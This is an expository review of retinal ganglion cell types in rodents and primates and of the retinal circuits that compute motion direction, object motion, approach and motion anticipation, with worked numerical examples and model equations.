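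The number of ganglion cell types may vary even among rodents. *Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents* reports 33 genetic groups of ganglion cell in *Rhabdomys*, a mouse-like rodent that is active by day. That figure comes from two animals. Nearly all the groups have a counterpart in the laboratory mouse.

### Primates and humans

Kim, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*, sorted macaque ganglion cells into types by shape and spacing and counted them. They injected a dye into the brain areas that receive optic nerve fibres. The dye travelled back along the axons to the retina, and bright light then made it spread through each cell's dendrites. The 19 types they distinguished made up about 97 per cent of the ganglion cells at middle distances from the fovea. Five types (ON and OFF midget cells,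 ON and OFF parasol cells, and small bistratified cells) accounted for about 80 per cent. Each of the others made up roughly 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

Gene sequencing gives similar totals. According to the 2021 review by Kim and colleagues, macaques have 18 genetic groups of ganglion cell in the outer retina and 16 in the fovea. Chichilnisky, whose laboratory has recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, estimated roughly 20 types in humans and perhaps 40 in mice in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020).

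Yan, Peng and colleagues (2020) sequenced 11,404 human ganglion cells from seven donors for *Cell Atlas of The Human Fovea and Peripheral Retina*, which gives the best estimates of each type's share in humans. Midget cells made up 86 per cent and parasol cells 10 per cent. The remaining 4 per cent fell into eight of the 12 groups they found. The midget share partly reflects how much of the tissue came from the fovea. *In Vitro retinal ganglion cell differentiation and enrichment under the scope* (Baakdhah and Sivak, 2026) puts midget cells at 90 to 95 per cent of primate ganglion cells in the centre, 40 to 45 per cent in the outer retina and about 70 per cent overall.

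### What some well-known types report

The table below lists some of the better-understood types. Two destinations appear repeatedly: the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals to the visual cortex, and the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps direct the gaze. The primate rows rely mainly on Baakdhah and Sivak and on the macaque study by Kim and colleagues. The mouse cells' destinations come mostly from Krieger and colleagues, Goetz and colleagues, and *Shared and distinct retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*.

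| Type | Species | What drives it | Where it projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midget (ON and OFF) | Human, macaque | Brightening or dimming at one or a few cones; red-green differences | Lateral geniculate nucleus |
| Parasol (ON and OFF) | Human, macaque | Quick changes in brightness over a larger area, including flicker and motion | Lateral geniculate nucleus, superior colliculus |
| Small bistratified | Human, macaque | Blue light coming on or yellow light going off | Lateral geniculate nucleus |
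| Recursive bistratified | Macaque | Movement in one preferred direction | Lateral geniculate nucleus, superior colliculus |
| Broad thorny | Macaque, marmoset | Small moving objects | Superior colliculus, lateral geniculate nucleus, another part of the thalamus |
| Melanopsin cells | Human, macaque, mouse | Overall light level, which they detect partly with their own pigment | Areas that control the body clock and the pupil |
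| Alpha (four types) | Mouse | Brightening or dimming over a large area, with a brief or a lasting response | Superior colliculus, lateral geniculate nucleus |
| ON-OFF direction-selective (four types) | Mouse, rabbit | Bright or dark edges moving in one of four directions | Superior colliculus, lateral geniculate nucleus |
| ON direction-selective (three types) | Mouse | Bright objects moving in one of three directions | Mainly midbrain areas that help steady the gaze |
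| W3, or local edge detector | Mouse | A small edge crossing the field; a weak response when the whole scene changes | Mainly the superior colliculus |

The column on what drives each cell can list only the best stimulus tried so far. Goetz and colleagues found no clear preferred stimulus for several of their types. They also found sets of types with nearly identical responses, but think bright light, colour or complicated motion might reveal large differences within these sets.

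The most common ganglion cells in mice are quite different from those in primates. Tran and colleagues identified nine related mouse types that make up about 40 per cent of ganglion cells. Goetz and colleagues matched six of the nine to cells they had recorded, and all six respond briefly and are strongly inhibited by light outside the centre of their receptive fields. Cells like these mostly signal small, local changes, whereas the most common human ganglion cell, the midget cell, is much simpler.

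### Why the fovea is an exception

In the fovea, the midget cell's dependence on a single cone preserves fine detail, but it rules out any computation that combines several excitatory inputs. For comparison, a Y cell with $n$ subunits carrying signals $s_1$ to $s_n$ has the response

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, s_i)$$

When $n = 1$ this is just $\max(0, s_1)$, which is also what a cell gets if it adds first and rectifies afterwards, so a Y cell no longer differs from an LN model. A cell driven by one cone can't detect that a fine pattern has shifted within its field, because the field is too small to contain a pattern. It also can't compare excitation from two places to work out which way something is moving. Inhibition from neighbouring cells still gives it a surround, so it does slightly more than copy the cone's signal.

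Other types exist in the fovea, but in small numbers. Yan and colleagues found 57 of their 58 human retinal cell types in both the fovea and the outer retina. Baakdhah and Sivak report that parasol cells make up about 5 per cent of ganglion cells in the human fovea and small bistratified cells about 1 per cent, and that there are no melanopsin cells there. Small samples could miss some of the remaining types. Cells 0.3 millimetres across could cover the retina once with only 14 cells per square millimetre. At that density, a square patch 0.18 millimetres on a side, about the width of the reconstructed human fovea block, would contain less than one cell on average.

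Midget cells look less exceptional away from the fovea. Their dendrites spread 5 to 10 micrometres across in the centre, but as much as 225 micrometres in the outer retina. Each cell there collects from several bipolar cells and many cones, so the argument about a single input no longer applies.

### Did primates lose these computations?

Primates appear to have fewer than half as many ganglion cell types as mice. Either their retinas do fewer kinds of processing, or researchers have not yet found many of the rare types.

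The best evidence for a real difference is that some populations have clearly shrunk in primates. Kim and colleagues report that four ON-OFF direction-selective types make up about 12 per cent of ganglion cells in non-primate mammals, but they found only one such type in the macaque, with about 1.5 per cent of the cells. Baakdhah and Sivak's explanation is that mice are active at night, have no fovea and need fast, innate reactions, while primates send detailed and fairly raw images to a large visual cortex. This is plausible, but it would sound equally plausible if the primate count turned out to be too low.

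One reason to suspect that some human types are missing is that few of the rarer cells have been sampled. Yan and colleagues sequenced 11,404 human ganglion cells, but only about 450 of them were neither midget nor parasol cells. All the rare human types have to be found among those 450, and a type with a 0.1 per cent share would contribute about 11 cells. In the mouse study of 35,699 cells, even the rarest type would have contributed more than 50. Mouse researchers can also breed animals in which chosen cell types glow, which makes it much easier to find the same rare type again.

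Some cell types that seemed to be missing from a species or group were later found there. Researchers had searched hard for direction-selective ganglion cells in primates without success until the macaque study recorded 26 of them in five retinas. In 2023 the neuroscience news site The Transmitter reported on another primate ganglion cell type that researchers had thought existed only in other vertebrates. A 2019 macaque atlas found no clear mouse equivalent of the midget cell, but Hahn, Monavarfeshani and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina*, compared gene activity across 17 species and identified rodent counterparts. This suggests that the midget cell is an old type that expanded greatly in primates, not a new one.

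Some rare primate types probably remain undiscovered, but their number is limited because each type has to cover the retina. If the 19 macaque types make up 97 per cent of the cells, 3 per cent are left. A human retina has a million ganglion cells and an area of about 1,100 square millimetres. If its types have similar shares to the macaque's, a missing type with 0.5 per cent of the cells would have 5,000 cells, and each would need to be about half a millimetre across to cover the retina once. Six such types would fit in the remaining 3 per cent, bringing the total to about 25. To reach the mouse's 40 or more, that 3 per cent would have to contain over 20 types, each with cells about a millimetre across.

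Such wide cells may exist, but 20 types of them would be surprising. The lower figure also fits the 18 to 25 types that Baakdhah and Sivak report from primate gene sequencing. The count could still rise if the 97 per cent estimate is off by a few percentage points.

Fewer types need not mean proportionally fewer computations. The Y-like parasol cells alone make up about a tenth of the human optic nerve.

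### Unequal shares of the optic nerve

With dozens of ganglion cell types, the eye sends the brain many versions of the scene at once, most of them covering nearly the whole visual field. These versions differ greatly in resolution because some types have far more cells than others. Of a million fibres in the human optic nerve, something like 700,000 to 860,000 belong to midget cells, about 100,000 to parasol cells, and only 10,000 to a type with a 1 per cent share. An equal split among 18 types would give each about 55,000.

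Two ganglion cells picked at random from Yan and colleagues' human data have about a 38 per cent chance of being the same type, mostly because 44 per cent of the cells are ON midget cells and 42 per cent are OFF midget cells. In the mouse the chance is at most 8.4 per cent, the share of the most common type. By this measure, the human optic nerve is less varied than a nerve with three equally common types, while the mouse's is at least as varied as one with 12.

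A type can be important even if it has only a small share of the fibres. Rare types usually have wide dendrites, so they need few cells to cover the retina, and the 2021 review by Kim and colleagues suggests that some may matter most in unusual but life-threatening situations. The computing needed to imitate a type also depends on how many inputs each cell combines and what it does with them, so the fibre count alone is a poor guide to how much computing the rare types would add to a replacement for the retina.

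## Detecting motion: direction, approach and objects that move on their own

Several of the rare ganglion cell types respond to movement, and so does the most common type in the mouse. Motion detection can mean detecting which way something is moving, whether it is approaching, or whether it is moving relative to its background. The Y cell fires whenever the pattern in its field shifts, whether a beetle is crossing a leaf, a hawk is diving or the animal is turning its own head, so its response doesn't distinguish these kinds of motion. A more specific response requires inhibition that arrives at the right place and time, which amacrine cells provide in the retina.

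### Which way something is moving

The rabbit cells that Barlow and colleagues described in 1964 fire strongly when a spot crosses their receptive field in one direction, the preferred direction, and stay silent when it moves the opposite way, the null direction. The object's shape makes little difference. In some cells, movement across a tenth of the field is enough to produce this direction-selective response, so small patches within the field must each compute direction separately.

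In 1965 Barlow and Levick proposed a mechanism for detecting the direction of motion, which Roska and Meister break down into four requirements. Each patch of the receptive field receives excitation from one place and inhibition from a place slightly to one side. The inhibition is delayed. The patch responds only if its combined input exceeds a threshold. Many such patches operate independently within one receptive field.

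In an example with made-up numbers, light at point B excites a patch immediately, while light at point A, a little to the left of B, inhibits it from 50 to 150 milliseconds later. A spot moving right takes 60 milliseconds to get from A to B, so the inhibition from A blocks the excitation from B. A spot moving left at the same speed reaches B first, and the patch fires at once, 110 milliseconds before the inhibition from A begins. This arrangement works only over a certain range of speeds. If a spot moving right took 200 milliseconds to get from A to B, the inhibition would end before the spot reached B, and the patch would fire for both directions.

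In rabbits and mice, most of this lopsided inhibition comes from starburst amacrine cells, whose thin dendrites radiate from the cell body in all directions. Bipolar cells contact these dendrites along their length, but the dendrites release their inhibitory transmitter only near the tips. A dendrite that extends rightward from the cell body therefore collects light signals on the left and delivers inhibition further right, as point A does in the example.

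This produces direction selectivity only if each ganglion cell connects to the right dendrites. Roska and Meister cite a 2011 study by Briggman and colleagues, who traced the connections in electron microscope images. The ganglion cells connected to starburst dendrites running in their null direction about ten times as often as to those running the opposite way. The tips of starburst dendrites also respond more strongly to movement away from the cell body than towards it. Movement in the null direction therefore produces stronger and better-timed inhibition.

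This account is incomplete. The excitation reaching the ganglion cell is already somewhat direction-selective, perhaps because starburst cells also inhibit the bipolar cells' output synapses. Starburst cells release a second, excitatory transmitter too, and Roska and Meister considered its role in direction selectivity unclear.

Mice and rabbits use directional signals in at least two ways. Movement in the surround suppresses the ON-OFF direction-selective cells, especially when it matches movement in the centre, so these cells mostly signal the direction of local movement. The ON direction-selective cells lack this suppression and respond well when the whole image slides across the retina. Their axons go to midbrain areas that steady the gaze by moving the eyes to correct this sliding. Gollisch and Meister point out that a neuron in the brain could also compute the exact angle of a movement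 from a weighted sum of the signals from several direction-selective cells. Mice without starburst cells behave markedly differently, so the animal evidently uses the starburst circuit.

### Direction selectivity in primates

Until the macaque study by Kim and colleagues, researchers thought that in primates the visual cortex, not the retina, computed the direction of motion. The macaque's recursive bistratified cells were highly selective for direction, averaging 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete selectivity). Neighbouring cells in the same retina tended to prefer similar directions.

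Kim and colleagues also made the first recordings from primate starburst cells. These cells responded to inward movement only about a quarter as strongly as to outward movement. The mechanism behind this preference seems to differ from the one proposed for other mammals, in which starburst cells inhibit each other through the transmitter GABA. In the macaque, a drug that blocks one main class of GABA receptor left the preference intact, but a chemical that weakens the feedback from horizontal cells to cones abolished it. The macaque starburst cell therefore seems to rely on the ordinary centre-surround receptive fields of the bipolar cells that excite it, so the circuit that sharpens images also helps to compute direction.

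How primates use this signal is unclear. If neighbouring cells of the macaque's single ON-OFF type all prefer the same direction, the brain can't work out the angle of a local movement from them alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that the preferred directions may follow the lines along which the image flows as the animal moves, but their sample was too small to test this. The evidence for humans is anatomical. The layers that contain starburst dendrites lie at similar depths in human and mouse retinas.

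### Objects that move relative to the background

When a person looks steadily at one point, the image still drifts over about half a degree of visual angle, or roughly 60 cones, at about half a degree per second. People still notice objects moving at a fraction of that speed. A circuit that detects moving objects must therefore ignore movement common to the whole image.

Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister (2003), in *Segregation of object and background motion in the retina*, imitated this situation with isolated retinas from salamanders and rabbits. They projected a striped disc 0.8 millimetres across onto a cell's receptive field and more stripes onto the surrounding retina. Both patterns jittered in small random steps, much as an image does when the eye drifts. When the disc and background jittered together, certain cells barely fired. When the two followed different random paths, the same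 cells fired vigorously, although the disc moved exactly as before. They fired similarly when the background was plain grey.

In the salamander, the effect appeared in fast-OFF cells, which made up about 60 per cent of the cells recorded. In the rabbit, it appeared in ON brisk transient cells, which fire briefly when light comes on, and in ON-OFF direction-selective cells. Rabbit OFF brisk transient cells showed much less of it, if any. The rabbit data came from only 29 cells in two retinas.

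Like a Y cell, the ganglion cell receives a short pulse of excitation each time the stripes in its centre jump. Polyaxonal amacrine cells, which have several long axons, detect background movement in the same way. They add up rectified signals from other bipolar synapses and produce a pulse each time the background jumps. Their axons carry inhibition across the retina to the centre, where it probably acts on the bipolar synapses and reduces the excitation they pass on.

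Baccus, Ölveczky and colleagues (2008), in *A Retinal Circuit That Computes Object Motion*, wrote the ganglion cell's input as

$$g(t) = \sum_{i} N\!\left(\frac{b_i(t)}{1 + \alpha\, a(t)}\right)$$

where $b_i$ is the signal of bipolar cell $i$ in the centre, $N$ is the rectifying curve and $a$ is the amacrine cell's activity on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of the inhibition, $\alpha$, came out at 1.04. At full activity, the amacrine cell therefore divides the bipolar signal by 2.04, roughly halving it.

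Halving the input silences the cell if the remainder falls below its firing threshold. In the example below, each jump in the centre produces 10 units of excitation and the cell needs 7 to fire. Each column covers 100 milliseconds.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation from the centre | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Inhibition, background moving with the centre | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
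| Input to the ganglion cell | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Does it fire? | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Inhibition, background moving independently | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input to the ganglion cell | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Does it fire? | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

With shared movement, the inhibition coincides with every excitatory pulse and the cell never fires. With independent movement, the cell fires at three of the four jumps and misses only the one that coincides with a background jump. The background moves by the same amount in both cases, so the difference in firing comes from the timing of its movement.

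### Testing the object-motion circuit

Ölveczky and colleagues tested the role of timing by making the background follow the same path as the disc, slightly earlier or later. The suppression occurred only when the two were aligned to within about 100 milliseconds. In the later study, Baccus and colleagues moved the disc and background in single steps, either together or in alternation. The ganglion cell's voltage response to a step was about half as large when they moved together as when they alternated, in line with the halving in the model.

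Baccus and colleagues also recorded from inside the salamander's interneurons to check that the proposed parts exist. Bipolar cells responded almost linearly, and their signals reversed when the dark and light stripes changed places. The rectification must therefore happen later, probably at the synapse onto the ganglion cell. Rectifying and adding the bipolar signals reproduced the ganglion cell's voltage with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.71 between the cell's own responses to two presentations of the same stimulus. This worked only with the fastest bipolar cells, and slower ones gave an average correlation of 0.1.

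Of the inhibitory cells Baccus and colleagues tested, only the polyaxonal cells produced pulses at the right times, about 26 milliseconds before the ganglion cell's response. Timing alone doesn't prove a connection, so they also injected current into single amacrine cells. Activating one polyaxonal cell reduced the response of nearby object-motion cells by 17 per cent on average and had no such effect on other ganglion cells. The average comes from only three polyaxonal cells, but it is direct evidence that they inhibit object-motion cells selectively. A whole moving background presumably causes much stronger suppression because it activates many polyaxonal cells at once.

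The circuit compares only when movement speeds up in each place, not the direction of movement. Ölveczky and colleagues found that it therefore also suppressed the response when the disc and background moved in exactly opposite directions. This rarely matters in nature, where an object is unlikely to mirror the eye's random movements. The method also needs those movements to be jerky, because a background sliding past at a constant speed would produce no distinct pulses to compare. Areas further along the visual pathway, such as the bird's optic tectum and part of the primate cortex, compare directions and can handle smooth movement.

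A population of these cells can also distinguish one moving object from another. When Ölveczky and colleagues showed two discs moving along different paths over a jittering background, fast-OFF cells fired over both discs and stayed fairly quiet elsewhere. Cells fired in synchrony if they were over the same disc but not if they were over different discs. In principle, the brain could use this synchrony to work out which cells are responding to the same object, though the experiment did not test whether it does. The signal is fairly slow, with a median delay of about 230 milliseconds from the start of the object's movement. It is strongest at first and fades over several seconds, as Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister (2007) found in *Retinal adaptation to object motion*.

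### The mouse's W3 cell

The mouse has a much more selective version of this cell, called W3, which makes up about 13 per cent of ganglion cells where it is densest. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2012) studied it in *The most numerous ganglion cell type of the mouse retina*. W3 cells have the smallest receptive fields in the mouse retina, so they expected them to carry the finest details of the image, as midget cells do in primates.

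Zhang and colleagues tested W3 cells, a type of ganglion cell, by projecting video from a camera on the head of a freely moving rat onto the mouse retina. Most other ganglion cells responded vigorously, but three W3 cells fired no spikes in 250 seconds. The camera could not reproduce the eye movements that partly steady the image in a living animal, so the film may have contained more motion than a mouse would normally see. They therefore also used a film of an approaching owl taken with a stationary camera, as a frozen mouse might see it. Over 12 seconds, the cells fired only 74 spikes in total across 81 positions in the scene.

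Zhang and colleagues could make W3 cells fire with simpler stimuli. The cells responded to both brightening and dimming, and to stripes as narrow as 23 thousandths of a millimetre, about the width of one bipolar cell's input. But movement far outside their centre inhibited them unusually strongly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a small moving object excites W3 cells only against a still or featureless background. A distant bird crossing an empty sky fits that description, and W3 cells are densest in the lower part of the retina, which sees the sky. They proposed that the cells serve as an alarm for predators overhead. The idea is plausible, but it is based on what excites the cells, not on how mice without them behave.

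*Inhibitory Control of Feature Selectivity in an Object Motion Sensitive Circuit* later identified an amacrine cell in the mouse, called TH2, that responds quickly to movement of the whole image and suppresses W3 cells. Unlike the salamander's polyaxonal cells, TH2 cells don't fire spikes. In *Population-level geometric filtering generates motion-coherence selectivity in the retina*, Ramakrishna, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that TH2 cells inhibit three of the mouse's four known object-motion cell types, including W3. The salamander evidence so far concerns a single polyaxonal type.

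Ramakrishna and colleagues also showed that W3 cells can respond in a crowded scene despite inhibition from distant movement. They moved a small dark object through a W3 cell's centre while dark squares moved around it. The cell kept responding well when the squares moved independently, even when they covered 36 per cent of the visual field, but squares moving together as a grid strongly suppressed the response once they covered 12 per cent. The condition that Zhang and colleagues proposed, a still or featureless background, therefore seems too strict.

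The shape of the TH2 cells helps explain this result. Their long outer branches respond best to stimuli lined up along them, and the branches that reach a W3 cell from far away point roughly towards it. A moving grid activates the branches aligned with its path at the same moment. Separate objects mostly cross the branches, and do so at different times, so they cause weaker and more scattered inhibition. Direct measurements support this explanation, as three squares in a line pointing towards the cell caused about twice as much inhibition as three squares in a line at right angles to it.

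### Do primates have object-motion cells?

Ölveczky and colleagues thought that the retinas of humans and other primates probably also detect objects that move on their own, because they seem to have the necessary parts. They cited reports that about 20 per cent of one broad class of primate ganglion cells add up light nonlinearly, and that the macaque has polyaxonal amacrine cells much like the salamander's. They also argued that the eyes make different small movements, so the brain has to separate objects from background before it combines the two eyes' signals. This is a reasonable argument that the separation happens early, but it doesn't show that it happens in the retina, because the signals stay separate for a while after leaving the eyes.

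Among primate ganglion cells, the broad thorny cell is the best candidate for detecting objects that move on their own. Roska and Meister list it as the probable macaque counterpart of the mouse's W3 cell and the rabbit's local edge detector because of its anatomy, strong surround, and responses to both brightening and dimming. These similarities are not evidence that it responds only when the centre and background move differently.

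Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that object-motion cells could explain the Ouchi illusion, in which a disc filled with bars seems to float over a background whose bars run at right angles. Because of the bars' directions, vertical eye movements mainly change the image in the background, and horizontal ones mainly change it in the disc. The two areas therefore change at different times, which would make an object-motion cell fire. The illusion does not prove that people have these cells, because neurons in the cortex that detect relative motion could also produce it.

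### Something coming closer

The image of an approaching object grows, often without moving sideways. In 2009 Münch and colleagues described a mouse ganglion cell, called PV5, that fires strongly when a dark shape expands within its receptive field but hardly responds when the same shape moves sideways. OFF bipolar cells excite it, and the ON pathway inhibits it through AII amacrine cells, which are part of the rod pathway.

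When a dark shape moves sideways, the image on the retina darkens at the shape's front edge and brightens at its rear edge. The darkening excites the ganglion cell and the brightening inhibits it, so the two cancel. When the shape expands, the image darkens at every edge, so no inhibition opposes the excitation. The inhibition has to act on the ganglion cell itself, because signals from opposite sides of the shape must combine there. In the object-motion circuit, most of the inhibition acts earlier, on the bipolar cells' output.

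A cell that just added up darkening and subtracted brightening would also pass this test. The two cells respond differently when an object approaches while the whole scene gets brighter, such as when the sun comes out. In the table below, the shape's edges change the light on a subunit by 5 units and the sun changes it by 2. The OFF excitation passes on any dimming, but the ON inhibition passes on brightening only if it is at least 3 units, and then in full.

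| Event | Changes in the subunits | Dimming minus brightening | OFF excitation minus ON inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark shape moves sideways | One −5, one +5 | 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Dark shape expands | Two −5 | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Dark shape expands while the rest of the field brightens | Two −5, six +2 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The simple dimming detector misses the last case, because slight brightening over a large area outweighs the dark edges. Münch and colleagues found that the real cell still responds strongly. According to Roska and Meister, the team attributes this to a high threshold in the inhibitory pathway, so that a sudden bright edge activates it but gradual brightening does not.

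Despite the name "approach detector", the cell also responds to a flashed spot, as all known ganglion cells do. Roska and Meister knew of no matching type for bright objects. They identify PV5 with one of the mouse's four alpha cells, the type that responds briefly to dimming, and list the macaque's OFF smooth cell as its probable counterpart. But a similar shape and response to dimming are not enough to show that the smooth cell responds selectively to approaching objects.

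Frogs solve the same problem differently. Their dimming detectors, cells whose synchronised waves help trigger escape, seem to rely on feedback from amacrine cells.

### Suppression during rapid eye movements

Wide-field inhibition also helps keep people from noticing the image sweep across the retina when their eyes jump from one place to another. These jumps, called saccades, last tens of milliseconds, and the image moves too fast for the eye to take in anything useful. The brain also suppresses vision at that moment. Roska and Werblin showed in 2003 that similar sweeps strongly inhibit many ganglion cell types in the rabbit.

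This suppression comes from spiking amacrine cells that respond to movement of the whole image. Gollisch and Meister suggest that the circuit may resemble the one for object motion. During a saccade, the centre and surround of every receptive field move together, so inhibition and excitation arrive together everywhere. On this view, object-motion cells are more sensitive to the inhibition, so even the small drifts between saccades silence them, while only a large sweep silences other types. This would explain much of the retina's part in saccadic suppression without additional circuitry, but no one has yet shown that the same amacrine cells produce both effects.

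A sudden shift of the surrounding image can also change what a ganglion cell responds to. Geffen and colleagues (2007) found salamander ganglion cells that normally respond mainly to dimming but respond mainly to brightening for a few hundred milliseconds after such a shift. Stimulating a single wide-field amacrine cell also moved the ganglion cells' responses towards brightening. Gollisch and Meister propose that these amacrine cells weaken the ganglion cell's OFF input, which responds to dimming, and release its ON input, which responds to brightening, from inhibition. The benefit to the animal is unknown.

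### Cells that do several jobs

A label such as "object-motion detector" describes how a cell responds under certain conditions, and the cell may have other functions. The salamander's fast-OFF cell signals moving objects and also encodes a new image in the timing of its first spikes. The rabbit's ON-OFF direction-selective cell combines sensitivity to direction and object motion, firing when a patch moves in the preferred direction and differently from its background.

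Some of the selectivity arises before the ganglion cells. In *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion*, Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015) found a mouse amacrine cell that is itself sensitive to object motion and passes this signal to ganglion cells. Interneurons have several functions too. Ramakrishna and colleagues found that TH2 cells also contact ON-OFF direction-selective cells and a cell type whose function is unknown.

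Roska and Meister point out that these circuits use the same few elements in different arrangements: small bipolar cells, rectifying synapses, pooling over space and inhibition from narrow or wide amacrine cells. Once a computer replacing the retina has calculated the rectified subunits, the object-motion formula adds little beyond a second sum and a division. The computing power needed therefore likely depends more on how many subunits the computer must track, and how often, than on how sophisticated the result looks.

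The list of jobs is probably incomplete, because much of the wiring remains unexplained. According to *Modular interneuron circuits control motion sensitivity in the mouse retina*, researchers have worked out specific roles for fewer than 20 of the mouse's roughly 60 types of amacrine cell.

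## Motion anticipation: signalling where a moving object is now

To catch or avoid a moving object, an animal has to know where it is now, but the retina's signals lag behind. Even in daylight, a cone takes several tens of milliseconds to reach its peak response, and later stages add more delay. Johnston and Lagnado (2015), in *General features of the retinal connectome determine the computation of motion anticipation*, put the delay between an object's appearance and the ganglion cells' response at about 70 milliseconds. A professional tennis serve travels 3 to 4 metres in that time.

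The resulting position error on the retina is the image's speed multiplied by the delay. If an image moves at 1 millimetre per second and the signal is 50 milliseconds old, the most active ganglion cells should lie 50 micrometres behind the image. In a mouse's eye, that is a little over one degree of visual angle.

People do not usually see moving things trailing behind their true positions. *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* describes the flash-lag effect, in which a light flashes directly beside a moving object but the object appears to be ahead of the flash. The visual system seems to correct the position of a moving object but can't do so for a sudden flash. The illusion does not show where in the visual system the correction happens.

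### Flashed bars and moving bars

In 1999 Berry and colleagues found such a correction in the retina. They recorded from many ganglion cells at once in salamander and rabbit retinas, using electrode arrays. The cells responded to a stationary flash 50 to 100 milliseconds late, as expected. But when a dark bar moved steadily across the retina, the salamander's fast-OFF cells were most active at the bar's leading edge, according to the review *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*. The rabbit cells that behaved this way were OFF alpha cells.

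Johnston and Lagnado made the same comparison one cell at a time in the goldfish. When they flashed a dark bar, 160 micrometres wide, on the centre of each cell's receptive field, the firing peaked 62 milliseconds later on average. When they moved the bar across the field at 0.5 millimetres per second, the firing peaked 46 milliseconds before the leading edge reached the centre and died away before the bar had left. At that speed, a signal 62 milliseconds late would have put the edge 31 micrometres behind its true position, but the measured signal put it 23 micrometres ahead. Three of the 25 cells showed no anticipation, and these had the smallest receptive fields.

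The correction works only over a limited range of speeds and contrasts. In salamander, rabbit and goldfish, it breaks down in most cells above about 1 millimetre per second. Goldfish cells anticipated bars moving at 0.25 to 1 millimetre per second but not at 2. According to Gollisch and Meister, Berry and colleagues also saw it fail for low-contrast objects. Within its range it can be very accurate. For objects with the size and speed of the small insects that salamanders eat, the centre of the patch of active cells coincides with the object's current position.

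### How the peak moves forward

Berry and colleagues explained the effect with three ordinary features of ganglion cells. The first is the width of the receptive field. A cell starts to respond when the bar reaches the edge of its field, so cells centred ahead of the bar are already active. Width alone would leave an equally long tail of active cells behind the bar, but the other two features shorten it.

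The cell's response has a biphasic time course, so light that first excites the cell inhibits it a moment later. The cell also has gain control, so it responds readily when a moving bar enters its receptive field and then becomes less sensitive while the bar is still crossing.

An LN model includes the width and the time course but not the gain control, and on its own it failed to reproduce the salamander data. Berry and colleagues therefore added a feedback loop. In simplified form, the model is

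$$u(t) = \sum_{x,\tau} w(x,\tau)\, s(x,t-\tau)$$

$$r(t) = g(v)\,\max(0,\,u(t)), \qquad g(v) = \frac{1}{1+v^4}$$

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{v}{T} + B\,r(t)$$

The first line is the usual weighted sum of recent light. The firing rate $r$ is that sum, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by the gain $g$. The variable $v$ is a running tally of the cell's recent firing that fades with a time constant $T$, and $B$ sets how much firing adds to it. The fourth power makes the gain fall steeply, from nearly 1 when $v$ is 0.4 to one half when $v$ is 1 and about 0.06 when $v$ is 2.

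In this example with made-up numbers, a bar moves at 1 millimetre per second towards a cell whose receptive field has a weight of 10 at the centre, 8 at 50 micrometres on either side, 5 at 100 and 2 at 150. The photoreceptors delay the signal by 50 milliseconds, so the cell's drive depends on where the bar was 50 micrometres back along its path. Time advances in 50-millisecond steps. At each step, half of the previous step's drive is subtracted from the current drive to imitate the biphasic time course, and $v$ keeps half its value and gains 0.2 times the last response.

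| Bar's true position relative to the centre (micrometres) | −100 | −50 | 0 | +50 | +100 | +150 | +200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed drive | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| After subtracting half the previous drive | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tally of recent firing, $v$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Response after gain control | 2 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

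The delayed drive peaks when the bar is 50 micrometres past the centre. The subtraction shortens the tail but leaves the peak where it was. With gain control, the response peaks when the bar is 50 micrometres short of the centre. If every cell in the population behaves this way, the most active cell at any moment is one whose centre the bar hasn't reached.

With the delayed drive alone, the response-weighted average of the cells' positions would be 50 micrometres behind the bar. After the subtraction it would be 16 micrometres behind, and after gain control it would be about 2 micrometres ahead.

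With the same numbers, anticipation fails at low contrast and at high speed. At a quarter of the contrast, the cell fires too little to turn down its own gain, and the peak returns to 50 micrometres past the centre. At 2 millimetres per second, the bar travels 100 micrometres during the photoreceptor delay, and the average ends up about 40 micrometres behind the bar. For a computer imitating the retina, the gain control adds only about seven operations per cell at each time step to the filtering.

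### Inhibition, coupling and other routes to the same result

The site of the gain control is less certain than its effect. *On the potential role of lateral connectivity in retinal anticipation* allows for it in both bipolar and ganglion cells. Johnston and Lagnado argue against bipolar cells because one bipolar cell can feed two neighbouring ganglion cells, lying at the far edge of one cell's receptive field and the near edge of the next. If the bipolar cell lost sensitivity, the first ganglion cell's timing would improve, but the second would receive a weak signal as the object entered its field, and the image would fade as the object moved on.

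Johnston and Lagnado found a different mechanism in the goldfish. Excitation reached most ganglion cells with no correction for the retina's delay, peaking 158 milliseconds after the moving bar reached the centre of the receptive field. The correction came from inhibition that amacrine cells send directly to the ganglion cell. They filled single ganglion cells with a chloride solution that disrupts inhibition in the filled cell and leaves the rest of the retina intact. In six cells, the peak of the firing moved from 18 milliseconds before the leading edge reached the centre to about 210 milliseconds after. The delay in the response to a flash hardly changed.

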